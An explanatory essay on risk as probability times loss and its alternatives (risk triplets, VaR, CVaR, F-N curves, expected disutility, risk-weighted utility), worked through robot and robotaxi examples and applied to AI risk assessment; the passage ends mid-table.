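# Risk as probability times loss, and its alternatives in the safety evaluation of AI and automated systems

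## Risk as probability times loss

Risk assessment is the part of safety engineering in which analysts work out what harm a system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Companies and regulators use it for reactors, dams and factory machines, and now also for driverless taxis, warehouse robots, medical software and large AI models. Analysts often multiply the probability of each harm by its size and add up the results to get a single number, the system's expected loss. People have argued for decades over whether that number captures what risk means, partly because they use the same few words for different things.

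A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC provide the guide as a common vocabulary for committees drafting safety standards. There is dispute over whether its list of harms is long enough. Severity is how bad a harm is on a stated scale, which can be a quantity, such as deaths or money, or only a ranking. For example, the EU's alert system for dangerous products has four grades of severity, which depend partly on whether the victim can recover, according to the risk lexicon of the British product-safety regulator OPSS.

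Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguish hazard from risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper that risk analysts still take as their starting point. In their example, the ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, but crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth carries a small one because the ship is a safeguard between the passenger and the hazard. They also distinguish probability from frequency, which can be counted over repeated trials. They use probability to mean a degree of confidence, so holding something 0.632 probable means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000.

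With those terms in place, expected loss is the sum over outcomes of probability times loss:

$$E[L] = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome over a stated period and *L* is the loss if it happens. For example, a warehouse robot might have a 0.02 chance per year of injuring a worker and a 0.0001 chance of killing one. Its operator values the loss at 50,000 for an injury and 10 million for a death. The injury contributes 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 and the death contributes 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000, so the expected loss is 2,000 a year. Over 10,000 robot-years, one would expect about 200 injuries and one death, with an average loss of 2,000 per robot-year.

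Half of that total comes from injuries and half from a death, but the total alone does not show this. It would also be 2,000 for a robot that injures workers twice as often but never kills anyone, or for one that never injures anyone but kills with probability 0.0002. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, adopts the formula as its main definition but notes that a single value does not show whether the risk comes from many small accidents or a few enormous ones.

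### Combination, product and triplets

Guide 51 defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity ...", without giving the formula of probability times loss. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses the same wording, and Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses nearly the same. The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 also uses the word "combination" in a close variant, which is given in *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, ERA. OPSS describes risk as "a function of" the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it causes harm, which also leaves open how the two are combined.

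Nothing in "combination" tells an assessor to multiply. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction*, a work on medical AI whose full title is *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025), lists several ways to turn likelihood and severity into one score, and the plain average of the two is among them. The choice changes the ranking. Suppose one risk has likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.9, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and another has 0.5 for each. Their averages are equal at 0.5. Their products are 0.09 and 0.25, so an assessor who multiplies will call the second risk nearly three times the first. It is also possible to form no score at all. Guide 51 has drafters state what is acceptable with respect to "both components of risk", and a committee could do that with one limit on severity and another on probability. (How lawyers ought to read the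 word in the AI Act is a separate matter.)

In practice, people define risk as a combination of probability and severity and then, without noticing the change, treat it as the product of the two. *Risk and Safety*, a sales page by the sensor manufacturer Keyence, quotes Guide 51's definition correctly and then, after "in other words", writes risk as severity times probability. The academic literature has examples as well. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) bases engineering risk on Kaplan and Garrick's definition and a few lines later computes the risk of each scenario as probability times consequence, a step Kaplan and Garrick declined to take.

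Their own definition starts from a list. An analyst asks what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences are, and records each answer as a triplet of scenario, probability and damage. The risk is the whole set:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

The set for the warehouse robot has two members. The analyst can order them from most to least damaging and add up their probabilities in that order. Each running total is the chance of a loss at least as large as that member's.

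| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Chance of a loss this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.02 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.0201 |
| Death | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

Plotting the last column against the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. The area under it is the expected loss: 50,000 × 0.0201 plus the remaining 9,950,000 × 0.0001, or 1,005 + 995 = 2,000. The product is arithmetically correct, but Kaplan and Garrick object that it reduces the curve to its mean and equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which they regard as plainly different. They prefer to call risk "probability and consequence".

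Unlike a total, the list can keep different kinds of damage separate, such as deaths and property losses, so nobody has to set an exchange rate between them. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce such a table for a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, in which each cell gives the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose. The list can also include an "other" entry for scenarios that no one has thought of, and the analyst must defend its probability just as for the listed scenarios. Later writers have added to the triplet. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), a work on autonomous ships, describes risk in four parts: hazardous events, severity levels, probabilities and the background knowledge on which the probabilities are based.

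*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) objects that the bare triplet is too vague to support an analysis, because it doesn't rank scenarios until someone chooses a measure that combines probability and consequence. That seems right. A buyer can't decide between the robot that only injures and the robot that only kills using only the two lists of scenarios. But this is a reason to have some measure, and expected loss is one of many. The Delft chapter reprints eleven formal definitions of risk from the social sciences. Two are versions of expected loss, one is the seriousness of the worst outcome alone, and another is the variance of the consequences. An analyst can compute any of these from the list of scenarios with their probabilities and consequences, which can't be recovered from the expected loss alone.

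The dispute, then, is only about defining risk as the product of probability and loss. Objections to expected loss do not apply to Guide 51, the AI Act, or Kaplan and Garrick, who were among those who raised them.

### The formula in AI risk assessment

Published work on the risks of advanced AI often gives no figure for probability times loss. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) base AI risk on both Guide 51's combination and the triplets, and they object that most public attempts to assess it measure what a model can do. A capability score describes a source of risk and is at best an input to an estimate of likelihood and harm. Some reviewers already mark companies down for not giving a figure for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a third of the marks on one criterion to developers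 who state their risk tolerance as quantified severity multiplied by quantified probability. One developer, whose framework referred only to "severe public safety risks", scored zero.

Others have written the formula down in full. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that watches a deployed AI system and restricts it when its risk grows too high. They begin from the US standards institute NIST, for which risk is a "composite measure" of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. "Consistent with" that, they define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period:

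$$R = E[L(\omega)] = \int_{\Omega} L(\omega)\,p(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Here *ω* is an outcome of the system's interaction with its surroundings, *L* is the harm in that outcome and *p* is its probability density. With a finite list of outcomes, the formula reduces to the warehouse sum. As before, the definition shifts from "composite" to "expected", and Banerjee and Raju offer no separate argument for the shift. Expected losses have the advantage that they add up even where the hazards are not independent, so an organisation can set a total budget *B*, require that *R* stay below it and divide the budget among the system's data, hardware and model. Measures of extreme loss do not in general add up this way. The weak point is measurement, because the software, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge, does not observe *R*, *L* or *p*. It infers hidden "risk states" from the system's behaviour, and its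 guarantees about true risk hold only if those inferences are well calibrated.

Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety has a longer product, which Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, set out as follows:

$$R = \sum_h p_h \, s_h \, e_h \, v_h$$

The sum runs over hazardous events *h*. For each event, *p* is its probability, *s* its severity, *e* the exposure (who or what the event can reach) and *v* the vulnerability (how susceptible they are to it). The result can still be an expected loss with the two extra factors included. Guide 51 counts exposure, and the chance of avoiding the harm, as part of the probability. The Delft chapter likewise breaks a flood risk into the probability of high water, the probability of a dike breach given high water, and the deaths given a breach. Suppose the warehouse robot drops a load with probability 0.2 a year and a worker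 is standing underneath one time in ten. Multiplying gives the 0.02 of the original example, and writing the factors out lets the operator see that a painted walkway might help as much as a better gripper. An analyst who starts from 0.02, which already includes exposure, and multiplies by 0.1 again will count exposure twice and report an expected injury loss of 100 instead of 1,000.

A third version splits the probability at the point where a malfunction turns into harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write

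$$E[\text{Loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

where *F* is a failure of the system, *H* is harm, *S* is severity and *A* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The middle factor is the probability that a failure gets through to cause harm, which depends on whether people can notice it and stop it in time. Srivastava and Sah think that developers spend too much on reducing *P(F)* and too little on this middle factor. From the formula they derive a rule for dividing a safety budget: keep shifting money between the two until the last dollar spent on either one reduces expected loss by the same amount.

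Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that in August 2012 installed software with a configuration error and lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes. They set the 440 million equal to *P(F)* × 0.9 × 500 million, where 0.9 is their estimate of the automation level and 500 million is the firm's maximum exposure, and conclude that *P(F)* was about 0.98 for each deployment. This calculation is wrong because the 440 million is the loss from one failure that had already happened, and a single outcome cannot determine the average over all deployments. A firm that faced a 98 percent chance of such a failure with each software update would probably not have lasted until 2012. They also use 0.9, a measure of automation, in place of a probability that they never estimate separately. Both errors carry over into their comparison of remedies (an expected loss of 74 million dollars with better oversight,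 45 million with better testing). The errors do not invalidate the formula, but they show how easily a realised loss can be mistaken for an expected one.

The derivation also assumes that harm occurs only through failure, an assumption that matters a good deal for AI. The three-part product follows once the probability of harm without failure is set to zero. But a warehouse robot can always meet its specification and still set a pace that injures the backs of the people who work beside it, and the equation omits those injuries. Srivastava (2026) identifies the assumption that harm requires failure in *R-BED*, a later framework that reuses the split, and adds separate pathways for harm from intended behaviour and harm from misuse. For intended behaviour, the expected loss is the probability of harm times its expected severity, with no failure term. For misuse, it is the probability of an attempt,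 times the probability that the attempt succeeds against the controls, times the expected severity of a success. Srivastava also sums only harms with a genuine numerical scale and rejects converting the others into money to include them in the total.

### Why assessors use it

The case for the formula is mostly practical, since it puts different kinds of loss on one scale. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) makes this case for automated vehicles. A reactor with a 0.01 percent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected loss of one life, which a manager can weigh against the price of a safety improvement. The US Department of Transportation at the time valued preventing a death at 9.4 million dollars and an hour of one person's travel time at 13.30 dollars, so preventing one death was worth about as much as saving 707,000 hours of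 travel. A planner who spends public money on both safety and speed has to make some such trade, even if some readers find the comparison repugnant, and the formula makes the rate explicit.

Goodall's main example is a 2015 Google patent. An automated car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and the software must decide whether to change lanes for a better look. The patent lists what could go wrong and gives each event a magnitude and a probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, for a penalty of 1. Losing the camera's present view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 percent, also for a penalty of 1. The largest penalty, 50, is for interfering with a planned right turn, and the other six entries total 8. Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only examples. He values the method because an investigator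 could ask for this table after a crash, trace the car's decision through it and dispute any row. A neural network provides no such table for its decisions. The method also always yields a recommendation, whereas a car that follows fixed rules can get stuck when the rules conflict.

This kind of audit checks the calculation but not its inputs, and in the warehouse case every input can be challenged. The total of 2,000 is the same for a robot that kills and one that only injures, so the average may not be the right summary. A probability of 0.0001 means one death in 10,000 robot-years, which is more experience than most operators will ever have with a single model, so the probability may not be known. Someone also chose to count an injury as 50,000 and a death as 10 million, and to leave everything else out, so what belongs in the loss is open to question too.

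## Average loss and extreme loss

The usual argument for ranking systems by expected loss is that an operator's losses average out to it over time. This assumes that the operator faces the same kind of decision many times and that the losses are independent, so that one accident does not bring others with it. It also assumes that losses add, so that two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one. If these assumptions hold, the average loss per trial settles near the expected loss, and an operator who always picks the option with the lower expected loss will almost certainly lose less in the long run.

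The argument works well for injuries in the warehouse. Over 10,000 robot-years, the operator will very probably see between 170 and 230 injuries, close to the expected 200. The argument works less well for deaths, because the expected number is one but there is a 37 percent chance of none.

Suppose a city can license one of two robotaxi fleets for 30 years. Fleet A kills exactly one person every year. Fleet B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a software fault that kills 1,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected loss of one death a year. Over the 30 years, Fleet A will kill 30 people, while Fleet B has a 97 percent chance of killing nobody and a 3 percent chance of killing 1,000 or more. The expected total is 30 deaths for either fleet, which is a good forecast for A but cannot occur for B. The average would be a good forecast for B only over many thousands of years,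 or across many thousands of cities whose fleets failed independently.

For this reason *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an introduction to the method by the Stanford risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025), calls the expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition of risk. She writes that it is useful to a decision maker who cares about average losses but cannot support the decisions of one who gives more weight to extreme losses. She wants analysts to report the whole distribution of losses, including extremes whose probabilities look small.

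### One fault in every copy

A company can easily build Fleet B by accident. Suppose it runs 1,000 cars and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing one person. If the causes are separate, such as worn brakes, there will be about one death a year, and five or more in only about 0.4 percent of years. If instead every car runs software with the same fault, and the same conditions trigger it everywhere, either all 1,000 deaths happen together or none do. Each car is as dangerous as before, so an inspector who examined one car at a time would find no difference.

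The difference lies in the correlation between cars. If each of *n* cars has a yearly loss with variance σ², and any two losses have correlation ρ, then the variance of the average loss per car is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

When ρ is zero, this variance shrinks towards zero as the fleet grows, which is why insurers like large pools. With any positive ρ, it never falls below ρσ², however many cars the company adds. The expected loss doesn't depend on ρ, so it doesn't measure how the cars' losses are linked.

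*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary work by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, applies this to AI agents that act for banks and other firms. It adapts the bank formula for expected credit loss (probability of default, times the share lost on default, times the amount lent) to give the expected harm from one agent: the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times how far it spreads. The paper then considers many agents built on one foundation model, a large general model that many products share. The shared model sets a floor under the extreme losses of the whole population, and adding more agents does not lower it. Nagaraj and Lee propose limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave calibration to real deployments as an open problem.

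They also claim that no amount of monitoring can substitute for prevention where harm is irreversible. That result follows from an assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so it does not apply when, for example, a reviewer can hold a payment for an hour before it becomes final.

External events, like software, can cause correlated failures. Paté-Cornell's examples are floods and earthquakes, which strike all the components of a plant at once and defeat backups that would otherwise fail independently. If a main system and its backup are in the same basement, where one flood could disable both, an analyst who multiplies their separate failure probabilities will underestimate the chance of losing both.

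Irreversible losses also undermine the premise of repetition because they can end the series of decisions. Fleet B would probably lose its licence after a fault that killed 1,000 people, leaving no later years to average over. Squair (2017), in *Confusion over Risk, Yet Again*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, illustrates this with "Russian dice", a game in which a player rolls a die and is shot on a six. Squair averages the faces, gets 3.5, notes that this is less than six and concludes that the game would count as safe if judged by expected value. This is a mistake because the faces are not losses. The expected loss is one sixth of whatever the player's life is worth, and anyone who values their life highly will refuse to play on that basis too. His distinction between reversible and irreversible losses still holds, because a player loses either nothing or their whole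 life and cannot make up for a bad roll with later good ones.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Banks have long used measures of the tail, the rare and very large losses at the far end of a distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define the two best-known ones for a chosen level β, commonly 90, 95 or 99 percent. Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest amount that the loss will stay within with probability β. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the remaining cases, so at the 99% level it is the average over the worst 1%. They show that one can compute it by a minimisation:

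$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\min_{a}\left\{a+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,E\bigl[\max(L-a,\,0)\bigr]\right\}$$

Here *a* is a trial threshold, and the expectation counts only the part of the loss above it. The lowest *a* that gives the minimum is the VaR. For Fleet A the minimum is at *a* = 1, where no loss exceeds the threshold, so CVaR is 1. For Fleet B the expected excess over a threshold of zero is one death, and dividing by 0.01 gives 100. Raising the threshold by ten deaths adds 10 to the first term and subtracts only 1 from the second, so the minimum is at *a* = 0 and CVaR is 100. Counting gives the same answer, since the worst ten years in a typical 1,000 years of Fleet B include one with 1,000 deaths and nine with none, an average of 100.

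| Measure, in deaths per year | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1 |
| VaR at 99% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at 90% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR at 99% | 1 | 100 |
| VaR at 99.95% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1,000 |

At the 99% level, Fleet B is safer than Fleet A by VaR but a hundred times worse by CVaR, though people describe both as measures of extreme loss. B's VaR is zero because the disaster is rarer than 1 in 100 and so lies beyond the cut-off, and it would still be zero if the fault killed a million people.

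The verbal definition can mislead when losses are discrete, as deaths are. Fleet B's average loss is 1,000 in years *above* its VaR of zero and 1 in years *at or above* it, but neither figure is the average of the worst 1% of years. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper avoids the problem by assuming continuous losses, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete ones. The general formula in *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario based value at risk* gives 1 and 100 for the two fleets, matching the minimisation.

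CVaR is still an average, so it can hide the difference between a very rare, extreme loss and a smaller, more likely one within the tail. If a Fleet C had a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 100 people, its expected loss would be one death and its CVaR at 99% would be 100. Both figures are the same as Fleet B's, although Fleet B's disaster is ten times larger.

The more serious objection is that minimising CVaR can mean accepting far more expected deaths. A fleet that killed 99 people every year would have a CVaR of 99, so a city that minimised CVaR at the 99% level would choose it over Fleet B. Over 1,000 years, the city would accept 99,000 deaths to avoid an expected 1,000. Here the average is clearly the better guide. This example suggests using CVaR as a limit alongside expected loss, or in a weighted mix with it, rather than minimising CVaR alone.

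### Choosing a measure by axioms

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose that roboticists first agree on the properties a sensible risk measure must have, then use only measures that meet them. They object to using the average loss because few passengers would be reassured to hear that a car does not crash on average. They also object to using the worst case as a general rule, because a car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would stay in the garage.

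To give the axioms a meaning, they imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's losses. The risk is the size of the deposit. Four of the axioms come from finance, where Artzner and colleagues used them to define a "coherent" measure:

- *Monotonicity.* If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
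- *Translation invariance.* A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
- *Positive homogeneity.* If every cost doubles, the deposit doubles.
- *Subadditivity.* The deposit for two robots together is never more than the sum of their separate deposits.

Majumdar and Pavone add that pooling losses which rise and fall together does not reduce the total deposit required, and that two robots with the same distribution of losses need the same deposit.

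CVaR, worst-case loss and expected loss all satisfy the six axioms. Expected loss is therefore as coherent as CVaR, and anyone who rejects it needs a reason other than incoherence.

The axioms rule out some popular alternatives, such as adding the variance of the loss to its mean. Majumdar and Pavone give a case with four equally likely outcomes, in which one controller's losses are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is better in one outcome and never worse. But its losses are more spread out, so its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, and a robot that minimised this sum would choose the second.

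VaR is not subadditive, which matters for copied software. Suppose eleven cities each license a fleet like B. In one scenario, eleven companies wrote the software separately and the faults are independent. In the other, all eleven fleets run the same code and fail together.

| Measure, in deaths per year | Eleven separate designs | Eleven copies of one design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 11 | 11 |
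| VaR at 99% | 1,000 | 0 |
| CVaR at 99% | about 1,005 | 1,100 |
| CVaR at 99.9% | about 1,055 | 11,000 |

With separate designs, the chance that at least one fleet fails in a year is about 1.1 percent, just over the cut-off, so VaR is zero for each fleet but 1,000 for the group. With copies, the chance stays at 0.1 percent and VaR stays at zero. A national regulator that set a limit on VaR would therefore encourage every city to buy the same software. Expected loss is the same for both arrangements. CVaR is lower for the separate designs, slightly at 99% and by a factor of ten at 99.9%. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

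Every measure that satisfies the six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, from the mean to the worst case, but the axioms don't fix the weights. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the weights from how people judge risk in a given setting. They also doubt that the axioms about pooling apply to low-level control. A humanoid robot might have one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it can't perform the two tasks separately, so there are no separate deposits to compare.

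A CVaR limit can also be inconsistent over time when a robot decides step by step. Suppose a robot must keep the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes at or below 10. Its first move leads with equal chance to one of two states. In one state the loss will be 20, 0 or 0 with equal probability, and in the other it will be 10 for certain. The worst two-thirds average 10 in either state, so the plan meets the limit whichever state the robot reaches. Judged from the start, however, the worst two-thirds consist of the 20, which has probability 1/6, and the 10, which has probability 1/2. They average 12.5, which exceeds the limit. Majumdar and Pavone propose applying a risk measure one step at a time and nesting the results, but they concede that the resulting number is hard to interpret.

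*A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Utne, 2025) adds requirements that arise during operation. A vessel or vehicle that plans its own path needs a risk measure that varies with place and time, covers both immediate and long-term risk, and accounts for uncertainty. The human supervisor needs information about the same risks. A yearly CVaR for the fleet meets almost none of these requirements, whatever axioms it satisfies.

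### Tail measures for language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to apply these measures to language models. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three other runs of language models acted as judges and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. SHARP combines the four scores *h* into one "log-risk":

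$$L=-\sum_{i}\log(1-h_i)$$

The logarithm stretches the top of the scale, so a score of 0.5 on one dimension contributes 0.7 and a score of 0.9 contributes 2.3. The formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The main result for each model is CVaR at 95%, the average log-risk on its worst 45 or so prompts. A buyer could set a ceiling on that number and exclude every model above it, regardless of the model's mean log-risk.

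Abhishek and colleagues stress that average scores hide tails. In their clearest example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly better mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a slightly worse tail (3.78 against 3.50). However, these are the only two of the eleven models that change places when ranked by tail instead of by mean, and some neighbouring models are statistically indistinguishable on the tail measure. The means also differ more than the tails in ratio terms, since the worst model's mean is about 14 times the best model's and its tail is about 5 times. The data therefore give weaker support for tail measures than the two fleets do. Abhishek and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores are not probabilities of real harm. Two of the judges were models under test.

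*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates a different quantity, the probability that a model produces a harmful output at all. Evaluators need this estimate when harmful outputs are too rare to turn up in an ordinary test. The probability corresponds to the 1 in 1,000 for Fleet B. A full account of the tail would also need the size of the loss, which for Fleet B is 1,000 deaths.

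Others have put CVaR into training. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to make a model avoid its most toxic outputs, on tasks that involve changing the sentiment of text and reducing toxicity. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that can follow different CVaR levels at the time of use, so cautious and relaxed deployments can share it. The paper's evaluation relies mainly on other models' scores, which may not match human judgment. There is also no rule for choosing the level, which the paper attributes to CVaR itself. That seems fair, because choosing 99% instead of 90% for Fleet B changes the answer tenfold.

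### F-N curves

Safety regulators show the tail with an F-N curve, which plots, for each number of deaths *N*, the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths on one axis and frequency on the other, usually on logarithmic scales. To decide whether a system is tolerable, a regulator draws a straight criterion line across the plot and requires the whole curve to stay on or below it.

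The slope of the line reflects an attitude to large accidents. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that with a slope of −1, frequency times deaths is the same at every point on the line. The line *F* = 1/*N* has this slope. Fleet A touches it at one death (1 × 1 = 1) and Fleet B at 1,000 deaths (0.001 × 1,000 = 1), so both are just tolerable. Fleet A still meets a steeper line, *F* = 1/*N*², but Fleet B exceeds it by a factor of 1,000.

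The F-N curve displays risk well because it shows what the average conceals. But Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that judging the curve against a criterion line can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts.

The verdicts can be unreasonable because they depend only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line. A system whose curve runs exactly along *F* = 1/*N* from one death to 1,000 is just tolerable, like Fleet B. But its expected number of deaths, which is the sum of *F* over all values of *N*, is about 7.5 a year. The regulator would treat it as no worse than a fleet with one expected death a year.

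Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, demonstrate the inconsistency with two plants. One has an accident that kills 10 people every ten years on average, and the other has one that kills 100 every hundred years. Each plant's curve just touches the line 1/*N*. If a regulator assesses the plants together and doubles the allowance to 2/*N*, the pair should again be just tolerable, with a score of 1. But the combined curve is highest relative to the new line at 10 deaths, where the score is (0.1 + 0.01) × 10 / 2 = 0.55. The pair appears to have almost half its allowance unused, although neither plant has changed. An operator could therefore get a failing plant passed by registering it together with a suitable neighbour.

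CVaR does not fully meet this standard either. Eleven independent fleets like B have a CVaR of 100 each but about 1,005 together, so a group of fleets that are each just tolerable would fall below a combined limit of 1,100. In finance, this reduction is the benefit of diversification and the reason for wanting subadditivity. Evans and Verlander consider it a fault when the verdict depends on how one groups the systems. Both views have merit, and which one applies depends on whether the fleets really share their losses. A bank can cover a loss on one loan with the profits on another, but a safe year in one city does not make up for a death in another.

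### Disutility in place of deaths

Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility, which keeps the probabilities and the averaging but lets the badness of an accident grow faster than its death toll. This is the strongest reply to the case against expected loss. Suppose the disutility of an accident with *N* deaths is *N* to the power 1.5. Fleet A's expected disutility is then 1, and Fleet B's is 0.001 × 1,000^1.5, or about 32. A regulator who thinks B is worse can say how much worse and why while still using an average. The two-fleet example is therefore an objection to using expected deaths, but not to using expected disutility.

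The reply also handles the grouping problem if the analyst scores each accident separately, because the scores of two plants then add. Paté-Cornell defends the same approach as rational. A person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, acts as if maximising an expected utility, and the shape of the utility function expresses the person's attitude to risk. She wants analysts to keep that attitude out of the risk estimate and bring it in only at the decision. When an AI system makes or recommends the decision, the attitude to risk built into it must match that of the person it acts for, so that person must be able to inspect and change the built-in attitude.

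The evaluator still has to choose the curve. With an exponent of 2, Fleet B scores 1,000, and with 0.9 it scores 0.5 and is the better fleet. Majumdar and Pavone call such adjustments "cost function hacking" and warn that they can produce irrational behaviour. Their axioms exclude them because doubling every loss must double the score, whereas an exponent of 1.5 multiplies it by 2.8. But choosing a level for CVaR is just as discretionary, and the exponent is at least a debatable claim about how bad accidents are.

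Industrial practice already contains such choices. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (Tewari and Paiva, 2022) ranks injuries at petrochemical sites on six levels and assigns them losses of 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which it describes as "rather arbitrary". One death is 1,000 and an accident with several deaths is 10,000. That is reasonable for a maintenance site, where an accident with several deaths would kill only a few people. Applied to the two fleets, the scale would give A an expected loss of 1,000 a year and B one of 10, because it assigns a disaster of B's size the same loss as an accident that kills a few people.

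One can also argue for leaving the curve straight. An exponent of 1.5 implies that 30 accidents a year that each kill one person are better than Fleet B, so over 1,000 years a regulator using it would accept 30,000 deaths to avoid an expected 1,000. Each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. A large accident can do further damage, such as overwhelming the hospitals or destroying a town, but an analyst can list those effects as separate losses. This seems better where the effects are known, because others can check the listed losses, which they can't do with an exponent.

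The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that the disutility reply puts the attitude to risk in the wrong place. Someone may hold that 1,000 deaths are exactly 1,000 times as bad as one and still prefer Fleet A, because they care about how badly things could turn out and not only about the average. Buchak, in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, therefore gives rational choice three components: utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out, the attitude to risk is a function *r* that turns probabilities into weights, rises continuously and takes the values 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. For a gamble with a worse outcome *x* and a better outcome *y* that has probability *p*, the value is

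$$u(x)+r(p)\,[u(y)-u(x)]$$

The calculation starts with the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of that improvement. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If instead *r*(*p*) = *p*² and each death counts as −1, Fleet A is worth −1 and Fleet B is worth −1,000 + 0.999² × 1,000, or about −2. B is therefore about twice as bad as A, even though each death counts the same.

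CVaR at 99% nearly fits the same formula. Its *r* stays at zero until *p* reaches 0.99 and then rises in a straight line to 1, which gives −100 for Fleet B. Buchak requires *r* to rise everywhere, which excludes CVaR, because a person who used CVaR alone would ignore everything outside the worst 1% of cases.

Buchak intends the theory as an account of what it is rational to prefer, as Briggs's review of her book makes clear (*Risk and Rationality*, 2015). That people misjudge small probabilities is a separate, psychological finding. Some of the motivation for the theory comes from a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which suggests that curved utility cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion, because a curve steep enough to explain caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones. *On Risk and Rationality* accepts this as a motive for theories like Buchak's,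 but argues that the theorem is less damaging than it looks when applied to a single person's preferences at one time.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "no deaths, after a 1 in 1,000 chance of a thousand" counts as a worse outcome than "no deaths" alone. The drawback is that utility then measures more than how bad the deaths are. A regulator can choose the same fleet under either theory. The choice of theory mainly affects whether the regulator must publicly justify a view about how bad large accidents are or a view about how much caution is reasonable.

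### When the tail has no average

Expected loss, CVaR and expected disutility all average over the tail, and for some distributions that average is infinite. The standard example is a power law, in which the probability of a loss greater than *x* is *x*<sup>−*k*</sup> for every *x* above 1. A smaller *k* means a heavier tail.

| Exponent *k* | Mean loss | VaR at 99% | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
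| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66 | 724 |
| 1 | infinite | 100 | infinite |

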